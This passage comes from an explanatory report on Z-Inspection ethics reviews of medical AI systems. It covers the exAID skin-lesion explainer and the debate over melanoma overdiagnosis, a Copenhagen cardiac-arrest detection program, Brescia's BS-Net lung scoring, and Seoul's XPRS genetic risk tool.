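Here A · B is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, and |A| and |B| are the lengths of the two lists when each is treated as an arrow in space. Arrows that point in the same direction score 1, and the score falls as the angle between them grows.

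The developers tried two ways of using these scores to group the issues. In the first, they reduced each issue's list of 768 numbers to two, plotted the issues as points on a flat map, and had the program search for clusters. This produced 12 groups but took some adjustment of the settings. In the second, the program linked each issue to the one most similar to it and treated issues joined by a chain of links as a group. This produced 11 groups without anyone having to choose the number. The program also ranked the issues in each group by how many others linked to them and how important those others were. The top-ranked issue was often a good summary of the rest.

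Most of the groups of concerns made sense to the developers. One combined a technical expert's concern that the training data did not represent the general population with an ethicist's concern that nobody could tell whether the software treated groups of people differently. A person sorting by requirement could easily have missed that connection.

The program also sometimes gave too much weight to single words. One group contained both a suggestion that giving outsiders access to the system would improve transparency and a warning that too many people had access to it. The program also grouped together every issue that contained the word "score".

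The mappers used the groups from the second method as a first draft for their discussion, and the experts found this helpful. There is still little evidence for the program, because its developers judged the quality of the groups themselves and had only one case to try it on.

The mappers allowed an issue in the final list to belong to more than one requirement. They also didn't rank issues simply by how many groups had raised them. Only two groups had noted that nobody had proved the software's clinical benefit, but the team included this among its five most important issues.

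The mappers at the invented hospital have only four entries to merge, so they don't need a program. They combine the two about alarms and the two about older patients. In each merged entry, they keep the technical group's description of what to measure and the ethics group's description of who could suffer. The engineers confirm that the entries in each pair describe the same model behaviour. The final document is a single list with the requirements beside each issue.

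### Resolve

In the last phase, the team decides what to recommend. Simple faults usually have an obvious remedy. For tensions, the team first uses definitions from the Nuffield Foundation report to identify which of three kinds of dilemma it faces.

A true dilemma is a conflict between two values in which serving one necessarily damages the other. Whittlestone and colleagues give the example of Antigone, who in the Greek tragedy must either leave her brother unburied or disobey the king. Z-Inspection teams advise owners facing a true dilemma to acknowledge it, choose, and explain their choice openly. Whittlestone and colleagues warn against leaving such choices to a cost-benefit calculation, because turning every value into a number can conceal controversial judgements. They would rather have members of the public discuss the options with help from experts.

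A dilemma in practice arises from present limits on technology, knowledge, time or money. The owners can use the system now and accept a sacrifice, hold it back while they look for something better, or do some of both. The team's advice here is often technical, such as collecting more data, running more tests or giving users a better way to report problems.

In a false dilemma, there is a further option that serves both values, and the team recommends it.

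The triage model has all three. Accuracy and fairness turn out not to conflict. The nurse suggests letting the model raise a patient's urgency but never lower it. As long as nurses judge as carefully as before, they will still find the 72 older patients they find now, and the model may catch some of the eight they miss. The engineers test this on the old records and confirm that it works.

The engineers could reduce the false alarms by making the model less sensitive, but then it would miss more seriously ill patients. Better data might reduce both kinds of error. The team recommends adding the results of a quick blood test and watching how nurses respond to the flags before any trial.

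The night queue looks like a true dilemma because there is only one doctor, and seeing any patient first makes another wait. The team recommends that the hospital publish its rule for ordering the queue and the reasons for it.

In the COVID-19 review, Allahabadi and colleagues recommend that hospitals have policies on consent and patients' rights in place before they start building such a system. During the first wave, the developers needed data quickly, and it was hard to get informed consent from patients in hospital.

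The final document sets out the issues, the tensions and the recommendations. If the engineers and their managers change the system's purpose in response, the team can write new scenarios and repeat the assessment.

A system that the team judges trustworthy may not stay that way, because engineers retrain models, hospitals replace equipment, medical knowledge changes, and people find unexpected uses. Z-Inspection therefore allows for later checks, which its founders call "ethical maintenance". Allahabadi and colleagues left these for a second stage of their review.

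### Where another team might decide differently

Some results should be the same whichever experts take part. Any team that asks for the triage model's results by age will get the same figures. But a team without anyone who treats older patients might not think to ask, and would then see only that the model found more patients than the nurses did.

Z-Inspection leaves a lot of room for such differences because, compared with other methods of assessing AI, it has few fixed rules and no standard list of common faults or required evidence. The result therefore depends more on the team members' experience. The initiative has offered training since 2021, partly to improve the quality of assessments.

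Teams also have to decide how much evidence is enough. The triage model missed 16 of 80 older patients and the nurses missed eight. One statistician might see this as a serious warning, while another might want several hundred more cases before concluding anything. Claims, Arguments and Evidence makes this disagreement visible but doesn't provide a way to resolve it.

Classifying a dilemma also takes judgement, and Z-Inspection teams do it by consensus. The doctor on the hospital team may see the night queue as a true dilemma because every queue needs an order. A manager could reply that the hospital might hire a second night doctor, which would make it a dilemma in practice. The recommendation would then change from explaining the rule to finding the money. The categories also overlap in the Nuffield Foundation report, which treats waiting for better technology both as a response to a dilemma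 in practice and as an option that can show a dilemma to be false.

Allahabadi and colleagues acknowledge that using the European guidelines as their framework drew their attention to some ethical concepts and may have led them to neglect others. A team could use principles from UNESCO or the OECD instead, since the procedure works with any list of values. The researchers also describe their mapping and consolidation as partly subjective.

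Five working groups in the COVID-19 review separately worried that radiologists might be swayed by seeing the software's score first, so another team would probably have noticed this too. The groups were not completely independent, though, because they all relied on the same scenarios and on information from the same owners. If the owners had left out something important, every group could have missed it. A better test would be to give two teams the same system and let each question the owners separately.

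## What changed when outside experts joined the builders of a skin-lesion classifier?

The outside experts on the skin-lesion project disagreed more with each other about medicine than with the engineers about software. They could not agree on whether finding more melanomas early helps patients, a question the engineers had not considered when they built their prototype.

### What exAID does

Melanoma causes more than 90% of deaths from skin tumours, and it can look like an ordinary mole, or nevus. In experiments, neural networks had recognised melanomas in images at least as well as trained dermatologists. But few clinics used them, and Andreas Dengel's team at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) thought the main reason was that doctors could not see how a network had reached its result. The team's prototype, exAID, is an add-on that explains the results of an existing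 network. It works with dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a lighted skin magnifier called a dermatoscope.

The explanations refer to patterns that dermatologists already look for, such as streaks, dots and globules, a mesh of pigmented lines, or a blue-whitish veil. *ExAID* (Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues, 2022) describes how the program finds them. A network turns each image into long lists of numbers before it produces a diagnosis. The engineers took images that doctors had labelled as with or without streaks, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart using these lists. This gave them a direction, called a concept activation vector, that leads from "no streaks" to "streaks". The further a new image's numbers lie in that direction, the higher its score for streaks.

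The program also calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise or lower the network's score for its diagnosis. It locates the streaks by blurring one patch of the image after another and recording which patches affect the streak score most.

Fixed rules then turn the scores into a sentence that names the patterns with moderate or strong evidence and puts any that count against the diagnosis after the word "despite". In one example, the network classified a lesion as a mole although its label was melanoma. The explanation listed streaks, irregular dots and a blue-whitish veil as evidence against that diagnosis, which would give a doctor reason to look again.

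The explanations were less reliable than the diagnoses. On test images from six collections, the network separated melanomas from moles with 78% to 100% accuracy, though the perfect score came from only 40 images. The pattern detectors scored 59% to 79% on a measure that combines missed patterns with false alarms. On two collections they were not trained on, they scored 50% to 57%. Lucieri and colleagues thought this was most likely because doctors had labelled the patterns differently in different collections.

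### The limits of its data

The training images limited where the prototype could safely be used. They contained no darker skin, so the prototype was suitable only for types I to III on the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by its reaction to sunlight. They also showed no moles on the genitals, on the nails or in the mouth, where melanomas look different, and no skin with tattoos, scars, piercings or burns. All the images came from dermatoscopes, so the prototype could not assess an ordinary photograph.

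Most of the images came from a few research centres, and nobody could guarantee that they represented patients of different ages and sexes. No clinical trial had taken place.

The DFKI team had not decided whether exAID was for dermatologists or for patients checking their own skin. A dermatologist could learn the program's limits and work within them, but a patient at home might not know that a scar or a mole under a nail made the result meaningless. The experts asked what would stop people from using the program outside those limits, and the prototype had no built-in safeguard.

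### What the dermatologists wanted

The experts spent much of the first two workshops discussing what the system was for. Two dermatologists on the panel explained that every examination ends with a decision to remove the lesion or leave it. Doctors often can't rule out cancer by looking, so they remove many harmless moles. The dermatologists cited about 6 to 22 removals for each melanoma found. Fear of lawsuits adds to the number, because a doctor is more likely to face a claim for missing a cancer than for removing a mole. A tool that reduced unnecessary removals would be very helpful.

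They also thought explanations would make doctors more willing to use such a tool. A doctor who asks a colleague for a second opinion expects to hear the reasons. However, dermatologists do not all define the patterns the same way, and many learn them from books or weekend courses. The panel's dermatologists wanted recognised expert groups to agree on the criteria and then test the tool against them.

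### Overdiagnosis

Specialists in evidence-based medicine, which bases treatment on the best available studies, raised the separate problem of overdiagnosis, the correct diagnosis of a condition that would never have harmed the patient. This differs from a false alarm, in which a doctor removes a suspicious mole and the laboratory finds no cancer. In a case of overdiagnosis, the laboratory does find a melanoma, but it would have stayed harmless for the rest of the patient's life, so the patient gains nothing from the diagnosis.

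*Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare* cites an Australian estimate that 54% of melanomas diagnosed in women in 2012, and 58% of those in men, were overdiagnosed. The figures come from Glasziou, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the magnitude of cancer overdiagnosis in Australia*, who compared the lifetime risk of a melanoma diagnosis in 2012 with the risk in 1982, when informal screening was rare. They adjusted the 1982 risk for longer lives, greater exposure to the sun and early melanomas that cancer registries had not recorded. For women, the risk rose from 4.4% to 9.5%, and they treated the increase as probable overdiagnosis:

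(9.5 − 4.4) / 9.5 ≈ 54%

These figures include melanoma in situ, which has not grown beyond the outermost layer of the skin. For invasive melanomas alone, Glasziou and colleagues estimated 15% for women and 22% for men. The co-design paper leaves out this distinction, which makes the problem look more uniform than it is. The estimates assume there was no overdiagnosis in 1982 and depend on the adjustment for sun exposure.

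Later research supports the general concern about overdiagnosis. *Estimating the magnitude and healthcare costs of melanoma in situ* (2024) estimates that 71% to 76% of in situ melanomas and 28% to 34% of thin invasive ones in Australia in 2021 were overdiagnosed. In a review, *Overdiagnosis of Melanoma In Situ*, Greco, Di Guardo and colleagues (2026) give a range of about 29% to 60% for melanoma overall. One reason for such a wide range, according to *Trends in histological subtypes of cutaneous melanoma in the Netherlands*, is that an unscreened population for comparison is hard to find.

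Overdiagnosis can also make treatment look more successful than it is. Suppose 100 people have dangerous melanomas and 20 of them die within five years, a survival rate of 80%. If doctors then find harmless melanomas in another 100 people, 20 of 200 patients die and survival rises to 90%, even though nobody lives longer. The specialists in evidence-based medicine therefore wanted to judge early detection by the number of deaths in the population.

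### Why the accuracy table needs another row

Researchers usually report a test's accuracy in a 2 by 2 table. A lesion is either a melanoma or not, and the test either flags it or doesn't. The specialists in evidence-based medicine argued that melanoma needs a 3 by 2 table, with harmful and harmless melanomas in separate rows. The following invented figures show why. An AI examines 10,000 lesions, of which 100 are melanomas.

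| Type of lesion | AI flags it | AI does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma that would cause harm | 40 | 10 |
| Melanoma that would never cause harm | 50 | 0 |
| Not a melanoma | 900 | 9,000 |

A 2 by 2 table would merge the top two rows and show that the AI finds 90 of 100 melanomas. Separate rows show that it finds all 50 harmless melanomas but only 40 of the 50 dangerous ones. An AI that found 48 dangerous melanomas and 32 harmless ones would score lower, at 80 out of 100, but it would be better for patients because it would miss fewer dangerous melanomas.

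In practice, nobody can fill in the top two rows. Doctors have no reliable way to predict which early melanomas will spread, and once they remove one, they cannot find out what it would have done. Training images carry labels such as "melanoma" and "nevus", so a network can't learn from them which melanomas are dangerous, no matter how many images with those labels it is given.

Even those labels are uncertain. Greco and colleagues describe a German study in which eight expert pathologists assessed 792 suspicious lesions. All eight agreed on only 53.5% of the lesions, and on 10 of the 73 non-invasive melanomas.

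### The dispute over early detection

The dermatologists argued that the longer a melanoma goes untreated, the more likely it is to spread. About 99% of patients whose melanoma has not spread survive for five years, compared with 27% of those whose melanoma has reached distant parts of the body. The dermatologists and engineers expected a more sensitive AI to find more melanomas early, including some that would otherwise have spread. Other patients would have an unnecessary operation, but it would be small and wouldn't require a general anaesthetic. They thought the benefit of finding more melanomas early outweighed the harm of the unnecessary operations.

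The specialists in evidence-based medicine replied that nobody had shown that screening for melanoma prevents deaths. One of them had co-authored a systematic review for Cochrane, an organisation that evaluates medical evidence, which had found no good trial evidence of a benefit. Overdiagnosis also raises survival rates, so higher survival among patients diagnosed early does not show that screening prevents deaths. Screening would certainly lead to overdiagnosis, and the specialists thought a doctor's duty to do no harm ruled out screening until the evidence improved. They preferred "timely" diagnosis of melanomas that matter to "early" diagnosis of all melanomas.

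The two sides also disagreed about how large the harm was. The patient representative objected that only a patient can judge whether an operation is a "small harm". *Impact of alternative diagnostic labels for melanoma in situ on management choices* lists repeat biopsies, scarring, pain and infection among the possible physical effects of overdiagnosis. According to Greco and colleagues, patients with melanoma in situ may be as anxious about the cancer returning as patients with invasive melanoma.

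The patient representative proposed informing patients and letting them choose. The specialists in evidence-based medicine doubted that patients' choices would be free, because the way doctors and health services present screening influences what they choose. They also thought that screening should not be offered until trials had shown that its benefits exceeded its harms. Patients might disagree. The team noted that most patients in earlier surveys supported the use of AI in skin cancer diagnosis, and that some might consider extra detection worthwhile even if it meant more overdiagnosis.

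Early detection may save lives despite the lack of trial evidence. The case for waiting is strongest when a tool would screen large numbers of healthy people, most of whom would not otherwise see a doctor about their skin. It is weaker when a patient has already come to a dermatologist with a changing mole, because the doctor has to decide what to do anyway. The disagreement therefore depended partly on who would use exAID.

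The chance that a flagged lesion is a melanoma also depends on who uses the AI. In the invented clinic figures, the AI flags 990 lesions, and one in 11 is a melanoma. If people used the same AI at home, where only 10 in 10,000 lesions are melanomas, it would flag about 917 lesions at the same error rates, and nine of them, or roughly one in 100, would be melanomas. The experts warned that accuracy would probably fall as well, because a test can perform differently in a different mix of patients. *AI-based skin cancer detection*, a comment on the wide release of a real app, gives their concern some support. It reports that the app's users had more skin lesions diagnosed than other people, and more claims for benign ones.

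The dermatologists and their critics agreed that doctors remove too many lesions, but the dermatologists were counting moles that turn out to be benign, while the specialists in evidence-based medicine were also counting harmless melanomas. A tool that prevented the removal of 500 benign moles and found the same melanomas would be an improvement for both groups, but it would not reduce overdiagnosis of melanoma. Dermatologists still debate overdiagnosis among themselves. *Dermoscopy and the Early Melanoma Concept* warns that dermoscopy may help doctors find melanomas whose clinical importance is uncertain.

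### A test for harm

The team proposed a test of whether an AI does more harm than current practice. It compares two kinds of error. A false negative is a melanoma that the AI or the doctor misses, and a false positive is a harmless lesion that either mistakes for one. A laboratory examination of the tissue establishes the correct diagnosis.

| False negatives | False positives | Result |
|---|---|---|
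| AI has fewer | AI has fewer | AI passes |
| AI has more | AI has fewer | Depends on the harm from each error |
| AI has fewer | AI has more | Depends on the harm from each error |
| AI has more | AI has more | AI fails |

Suppose dermatologists and the AI examine the same 10,000 lesions, 100 of which are melanomas. The dermatologists miss 14 melanomas and remove 820 other lesions. The AI misses 10 melanomas and flags 900 other lesions. Because the AI has fewer false negatives but more false positives, it is disputable which did better.

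If doctors followed the AI, they would find four more melanomas and perform 80 more unnecessary removals, or 20 for each extra melanoma. Someone would find the AI acceptable if they thought missing a melanoma was more than 20 times as bad as removing a harmless mole. Many dermatologists would probably agree. The same ratio could be unacceptable if a false positive led to brain surgery, the team's example of a far more serious mistake.

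Overdiagnosis makes the result harder to interpret. The 80 removals might well be worthwhile if all four extra melanomas were dangerous. If all four were harmless, 80 people would have an unnecessary operation, four more would receive a needless cancer diagnosis, and nobody would benefit. In the 3 by 2 table, all 10 melanomas that the AI missed were dangerous. If only six of the 14 that the dermatologists missed were dangerous, the AI would miss four more dangerous melanomas, even though it found four more melanomas in total.

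The harm test can't detect overdiagnosis, because a laboratory confirms a harmless melanoma as a melanoma. The test uses the same two categories that the specialists in evidence-based medicine had rejected. An AI could therefore make fewer errors of both kinds, pass the test, and still increase overdiagnosis.

The test is also difficult because doctors send a lesion to the laboratory only after removing it. They may learn that they missed a melanoma only if they follow the patient for long enough. The team did recommend testing AI in real clinics as well as on old images, and comparing its advice there with doctors' assessments.

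### Could a bias towards lighter skin be fair?

Some of the experts used exAID to question the common assumption that a biased tool is unethical. They compared it with a commercial program that predicted patients' health needs. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, which was unfair because patients with the same needs should have the same access to care.

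They argued that melanoma is different because the needs differ. It is 20 to 30 times less common among black people than among white people. Under a classical idea of fairness, equal cases should be treated equally, and unequal cases in proportion to their differences. By that standard, it could be fair to put more resources into a tool for lighter skin, and the tool's bias would be the reason it is fair.

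The team also recorded several objections. Black people are less likely to develop melanoma but more likely to die if they do, partly because doctors diagnose it later. The experts in population health therefore wanted the system to reduce both overdiagnosis among white patients and underdiagnosis among everyone else. Overdiagnosis, which is most common among the richest and best-educated people, may also explain part of the difference in frequency. A rare disease is still serious for the person who has it, so the makers would have to warn patients clearly about the bias or recalibrate the tool for particular groups.

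The team did not reach a verdict on exAID's bias, but it maintained that statistical bias should not lead to automatic rejection. That conclusion is reasonable, although the argument for it proves less than it seems to. Differences in need might justify building a tool for one group first, but not using it on people for whom it does not work. Restricting exAID to people with lighter skin would prevent such use if someone enforced the restriction.

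The overdiagnosis dispute also weakens the case for starting with lighter skin. If the specialists in evidence-based medicine are right, extra detection helps least in a group that already has many unnecessary diagnoses, and is more likely to help people whose melanomas doctors find too late. That would be a reason to collect images of darker skin early.

### What changed and what was left to do

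The discussions led DFKI to redefine the system's main aim, which had been to help dermatologists understand a network's decisions. The co-design paper does not give the new wording, so the size of this change is hard to judge. The clearest change concerns overdiagnosis, which the engineers had not addressed in the first prototype. By the end of the evaluation, the team had concluded that the project must address it before deployment.

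The experts leaned towards a tool that supports doctors, partly because in some countries a self-diagnosis program could make its designers liable for mistakes. They warned that doctors could still become less vigilant over time if they came to regard the AI as highly accurate. An ethicist suggested borrowing from genetic counselling, in which a trained person helps patients understand the meaning and limits of a test result.

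Some advice created new problems for the engineers. Improving the system might require storing patients' images, which European data protection law allows only with explicit consent. The dermatologists added that many doctors don't want to keep these images, because a patient could use them as evidence in a lawsuit.

Much of the process, including the work with patient groups, was still being planned when the team published its account in 2021. The engineers still had to revise the design, check it with the experts, work out the details, and build and test a new prototype. The participants wrote the account themselves, and it documents how their thinking changed more than how the software did.

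### What became of exAID

In January 2022, Lucieri and colleagues described the co-design as "ongoing" and said doctors had to test exAID in practice before anyone could use it in clinics. They also wanted a committee of dermatologists to agree on the definitions of the skin patterns before any clinical trial, much as the panel's dermatologists had recommended. The workshops may have prompted this, but the dermatologist Stephan Braun co-authored both papers and could have suggested it independently.

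The overdiagnosis debate was less evident. The program still sorted lesions into melanomas and moles, and the paper's main text did not discuss overdiagnosis. Lucieri and colleagues hoped that exAID would become "an effective screening tool", although screening was the use that the specialists in evidence-based medicine had objected to most. A technical paper need not cover every decision about a system's purpose, but this one gave no indication that the purpose had changed.

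On its undated website for exAID, DFKI presents the system as a showcase for clinical practice and education. The system has one mode for diagnosis and another that lets trainee dermatologists and researchers explore the images and look for errors in the model.

Another research group ran the kind of user test exAID still needed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), 116 clinicians assessed images without AI, then with an AI's diagnoses, and then with explanations as well. The explanations increased their trust in the AI and their confidence in their own diagnoses. This supports DFKI's original idea that explanations could make doctors more willing to use AI. The result does not settle the panel's dispute, because a doctor can confidently and correctly diagnose a melanoma that would never have caused harm.

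DFKI has since worked on other skin-lesion software. Its *SkinDoc* describes a research prototype for remote consultations that analyses ordinary clinical photographs and marks the areas that influenced its result. A doctor makes the final diagnosis. Lucieri speaks for the project in a press release on idw, a German science news service. The prototype went on display at the German Museum of Technology in Berlin in January 2025.

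DFKI researchers have also worked on the shortage of images of darker skin. In *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Watanabe, Frolov and colleagues (2026), including Lucieri and Dengel, used AI to generate skin images for testing whether melanoma classifiers work equally well for different groups. Three existing classifiers showed similar patterns of performance on generated and real images. heise online's *DFKI project* reports that DFKI demonstrated the technology, MedGenAI, at the Hannover Messe trade fair, and that developers can also use such images to reduce bias in their models. The generator was trained on a public collection that had also supplied images for exAID. If that collection contains few melanomas on darker skin, the generated images of them may not be realistic enough to show how a classifier would perform on real patients.

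## Does it matter whether the experts arrive before or after the system is built?

The skin-lesion experts arrived early enough to question what exAID was for, but no clinic had tried it, so they had to base their arguments on studies of other tools. Of three other Z-Inspection reviews, one examined a system in regular use, one a system that a hospital had introduced during an emergency, and one a prototype. The systems, panels and owners all differed, so any comparison is rough.

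### Copenhagen: a system already in use

When a person's heart stops, the chance of survival falls by roughly 10% for each minute without resuscitation. The patient is unconscious, so the dispatcher must recognise the cardiac arrest from someone else's description. Copenhagen's dispatchers missed about a quarter of cardiac arrests. Fewer than 1% of emergency calls concern a cardiac arrest, and each of the city's about 65 dispatchers handles only 10 to 20 such calls a year.

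A team at the city's emergency medical services, led by Stig Nikolaj Blomberg, commissioned a start-up to build a program that could help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest. It transcribes each call and looks for patterns in the questions and answers. If a caller says that the patient is unconscious and has blue lips, for example, an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher must then ask again whether the patient is conscious and breathing, but may ignore the alert after that. An earlier version also analysed background noise, because gasping is a strong sign of cardiac arrest. Passing buses and scraping chairs sounded similar enough to cause many false alarms, so the final version uses only words.

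Blomberg's team first tested the program on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned cardiac arrests. It found more of the arrests than the dispatchers had and took a median of 44 seconds to recognise them, compared with 54. Ten seconds would make little difference to most patients, but in some calls the program recognised the arrest minutes earlier. However, only 21% of its alarms were correct, compared with 33% of the dispatchers'.

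A randomised trial of 5,242 calls followed, from September 2018 to January 2020, in which dispatchers saw the program's alerts in some calls but not in others. The program again detected more cardiac arrests than dispatchers working alone, but dispatchers who saw the alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than those who didn't. Fewer than one in five alerts were correct. The trial did not measure survival, which Blomberg's team said would have required several centres or about eight years. The service put the program into regular use in autumn 2020, before the team published these results.

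*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) describes the review, in which about 30 experts took part. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) puts attendance at the review's four online workshops at 23, 29, 23 and 8, including Blomberg and a colleague. The panel excluded the start-up because of a possible conflict of interest, and never saw in detail how the program worked. But it had the trial's results, and it confirmed them using anonymous data on the calls from Blomberg's team, including how quickly the dispatcher and the program recognised each arrest.

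### Why the alerts did not help

According to Amann and colleagues, dispatchers rarely acted adequately on the alerts, although they knew how well the program had performed. The panel suggested several reasons. Dispatchers may have grown tired of false alarms. They could not see which words had triggered an alert or how confident the program was. They may also have thought the program was there to expose their mistakes. Dispatchers had helped design the alert, and the panel wondered whether they had preferred one that put little pressure on them.

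The panel presented these as hypotheses that still needed checking, but in their first recommendation Zicari and colleagues treat the dispatchers' lack of trust as a finding of the trial. The trial measured how often dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest, so it could not show why they ignored an alert. The alarm was wrong four times out of five, and a dispatcher who was wary of it may have understood it well.

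The panel recommended showing dispatchers which words contributed most to an alert. Amann and colleagues examined whether such explanations would help. With them, a dispatcher could dismiss an alert that rested on a misheard word, and engineers could more easily find errors or unfair patterns. But most methods for explaining a neural network only approximate what it does, so an explanation can be wrong even when the prediction is right. In some experiments, explanations did not make people more likely to follow a system's advice, and made its mistakes harder to notice. Some researchers argue that doctors care more about whether a tool has been properly tested than about how it works.

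Amann and colleagues concluded that the value of explanations depends on factors such as how well the system's makers have validated it, who uses it and how much it influences the decision. During an emergency call, the dispatcher would also need time to read the explanation.

The panel also asked whether dispatchers should be free to ignore the program if it finds more cardiac arrests than people do. Making them follow every alert might save lives, but it would also mean acting on many false alarms. Prolonged chest compressions can break the ribs of someone who doesn't need them, and an ambulance sent to a false alarm is not available to anyone else. The panel considered one of the biggest risks to be that the program would wrongly overrule a dispatcher.

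Other problems were unrelated to the trial's result, and experts could have raised most of them years earlier from a description of the project and its data. The start-up had trained the program only on Danish calls, and it missed more cardiac arrests when callers spoke another language or a strong dialect. Some dispatchers could speak English or German, so the program was worst at calls that a person might have handled well. The program also had no European certification as a medical device, which the panel thought it very likely needed. A research ethics committee had waived its review of the trial, and only the dispatchers had given written consent.

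The owners could still change a good deal. The panel suggested training the program on a more representative set of calls, or warning dispatchers when a call was unlike those in the training data. It also suggested studying whether different questions from dispatchers would make the program more accurate, and involving possible future patients and callers in a redesign.

The panel listed the program's unclear benefit as an ethical issue, but none of its five preliminary recommendations was to suspend the program. One reason may be that the alerts had not made dispatchers worse at recognising cardiac arrests. More broadly, the panel concluded that independent experts should be able to assess such a system before anyone deploys it.

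### Brescia: a system built in an emergency

In March 2020, radiologists at the Spedali Civili hospital in Brescia introduced a way of grading lung damage in COVID-19 patients. They divided the lungs on a chest X-ray into six zones and scored each from 0 to 3. The hospital made scoring compulsory at the height of the first wave. Engineers and radiologists at the local university then built BS-Net, a set of neural networks that estimates the scores. They trained and tested it on 4,703 X-rays the hospital had taken in about a month.

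BS-Net went into experimental use in December 2020. By mid-April 2021 it had processed more than 19,000 images, but radiologists had viewed only a fraction of its scores on the dedicated screen. The hospital was no longer overwhelmed and scoring had become voluntary, so the panel was reviewing an emergency tool after the worst had passed.

In an earlier version of the software, radiologists could see its score only after giving their own. They asked to see it sooner because this suited their work better, and the developers made it visible from the start. Five of the working groups noted that seeing the score first could sway radiologists. Three radiologists from outside the hospital explained that assessing a chest X-ray takes two or three minutes, and that doctors would not use software that added to that time. But they also said that a score already on the screen can bias a radiologist,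 especially an inexperienced one.

This problem became clear through use. An early panel might well have approved the original order without learning that radiologists would object to it. The problem is also fairly easy to fix. For example, the developers could hide the score from trainee radiologists until they had entered their own. Allahabadi and colleagues report that the hospital had begun to study how the software affected trainees.

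A second issue, the independent radiologists pointed out, was that the score reflects how dense the lungs look, and many conditions make lungs look dense. The score goes up whether part of a lung has filled with fluid or collapsed. It also depends on how deeply the patient breathes in, so it could change after doctors put in a breathing tube even if the disease had not. The radiologists therefore did not consider the software reliable for following a patient over time. That is a serious limitation, because one reason for introducing the score was to help doctors communicate how the disease was developing.

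This would be much harder to fix than the order of the screens. The engineers had trained BS-Net to reproduce the hospital's scores, so training it on more X-rays scored the same way would make its scores more consistent but would not enable it to distinguish fluid from collapse. To fix that, the team would have to reconsider what the software should predict, which it had decided before building anything.

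The panel also asked whether a hospital may accept lower standards in a pandemic. One argument in favour is that the software should be compared with the doctors who would otherwise do the work. If they are exhausted, better-than-average software could help patients even if it is worse than a rested specialist. The argument against is that overwhelmed doctors are likely to leave more of the decision to the software, which makes its errors more dangerous.

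Allahabadi and colleagues accept that hospitals may sometimes have to lower their standards, provided they do so openly, record the changes and monitor the results. They also say that a test should match the conditions in which doctors will use the software. A result from the first wave therefore cannot justify using BS-Net in a quiet year, when the radiologists are no longer exhausted.

The Brescia case also shows that owners of a working system don't always have money at stake. Nobody involved had a commercial interest in BS-Net, the developers had published the model and its data, and radiologists could choose not to use it. The developers had less to lose from criticism than a company selling a product, although the hospital and university still hoped to improve their reputations.

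### Seoul: a prototype

In April 2026, Beuthan and colleagues published the third review, which concerned XPRS, the Seoul National University tool for type 2 diabetes. Hundreds or thousands of small genetic differences each slightly raise or lower a person's risk of the disease. A polygenic risk score adds up their effects, but a doctor who receives only the total cannot tell what produced it.

XPRS divides the total among genes and individual variants using Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among everything that contributed to it. As a simplified example, suppose each copy of a variant adds 0.02 to the score and people carry one copy on average. Someone with two copies is then 0.02 above average because of that variant. The sum of all such differences is the gap between this person's score and the average score. XPRS's charts show where a person stands in the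 population and which genes matter most.

"Early" is relative here, because XPRS was already a working prototype. The technical experts placed it at level 5 to 6 on a nine-level scale of technological maturity. Its makers had chosen their data but could still decide who should use the tool and for what.

The medical group, which found the tool's clinical purpose unclear, also doubted that the charts would help doctors talk to patients. A genetically correct explanation can still be useless in a short appointment. The group wanted separate explanations for doctors and patients, with clear statements of what the score should not be used for. Otherwise, a patient might mistake a risk for a diagnosis. The group also wanted the tool to show genetic risk alongside weight, smoking, diet and exercise, which patients can act on but a chart of genes leaves out.

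The technical group wanted XPRS to show a confidence level and to warn doctors when a patient's genes were unlike those in the training data. The Copenhagen panel had recommended a similar warning, but only after dispatchers had started receiving alerts. The Seoul group also recognised that doctors would start to ignore warnings if there were too many.

The group also proposed that doctors should stop using the tool if its accuracy fell below a medically acceptable level. It did not say what that level should be, or whether the developers, hospitals or regulators should enforce it. Both would have been hard to specify without knowing which medical decisions the tool was meant to support.

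The ethics, law and human rights group first noted that a good tool could support people's right to health and their right to share in the benefits of science. It then raised concerns about physical and mental integrity, privacy, equality, and children. A risk estimate for a child may become less accurate as the child grows, but the family may take it as certain and worry for years. The group therefore wanted a professional to interpret any child's score. It also asked how people could exercise a right not to know their risk, and warned that insurers or employers might misuse the scores.

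### Trying out HUDERIA

HUDERIA, the Council of Europe assessment that this group tried out, covers democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. It has four steps. Assessors first look for risks in the system's design, its intended use and the setting where people will use it. They then consult the people it may affect, judge how serious the possible harms are, and plan how to reduce them. To judge a harm, they consider how severe and widespread it would be, how likely it is, and whether it is reversible.

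The Seoul trial focused on the first step. The experts discussed their concerns openly, compared them in small groups with answers drafted by ChatGPT, and then agreed on the main points as a whole group. When someone questioned a point in the drafts, nobody in the group could explain why it was there.

Beuthan and colleagues concluded that the methods complement each other. Z-Inspection let the experts explore a problem in depth, while HUDERIA gave them a legal structure for sorting the risks. This is plausible, but the trial was a limited test. HUDERIA's second step is more rigorous than Z-Inspection about identifying and involving the people affected, which is where Z-Inspection teams have been weakest, but Beuthan and colleagues do not report consulting any patients.

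They do not report any change to XPRS either. The medical group said the discussions strengthened the case for treating explanation as a main aim of the design. The researchers next plan to study whether the explanations improve users' understanding, decisions and sense of how far to trust the score. This is worth doing before doctors start using the tool, because the Copenhagen emergency-call program did well on recordings but its success did not carry over to the people who were supposed to use it.

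### What each panel could see and change

| System | Stage at review | Main evidence available | What the owners could still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency-call program, Copenhagen | In regular use | A study of 108,607 recorded calls and a randomised trial | The alert, the training data, dispatchers' training and questions |
| BS-Net, Brescia | In experimental use | Tests on about 450 X-rays and radiologists' experience | When the score appears, advice to users, and the model through retraining |
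| XPRS, Seoul | Prototype | Tests on genetic databases | The purpose, the intended users, the explanations and the amount of genetic data |

An early panel can save the most work, because changing the purpose of a prototype may take little more than a few meetings. The skin-lesion team redefined its system's main aim at this stage. But early reviewers have to rely heavily on predictions. The Seoul experts could say that doctors might misunderstand the charts, but not how often. They listed many possible harms but had little evidence for deciding which ones deserved the engineers' time.

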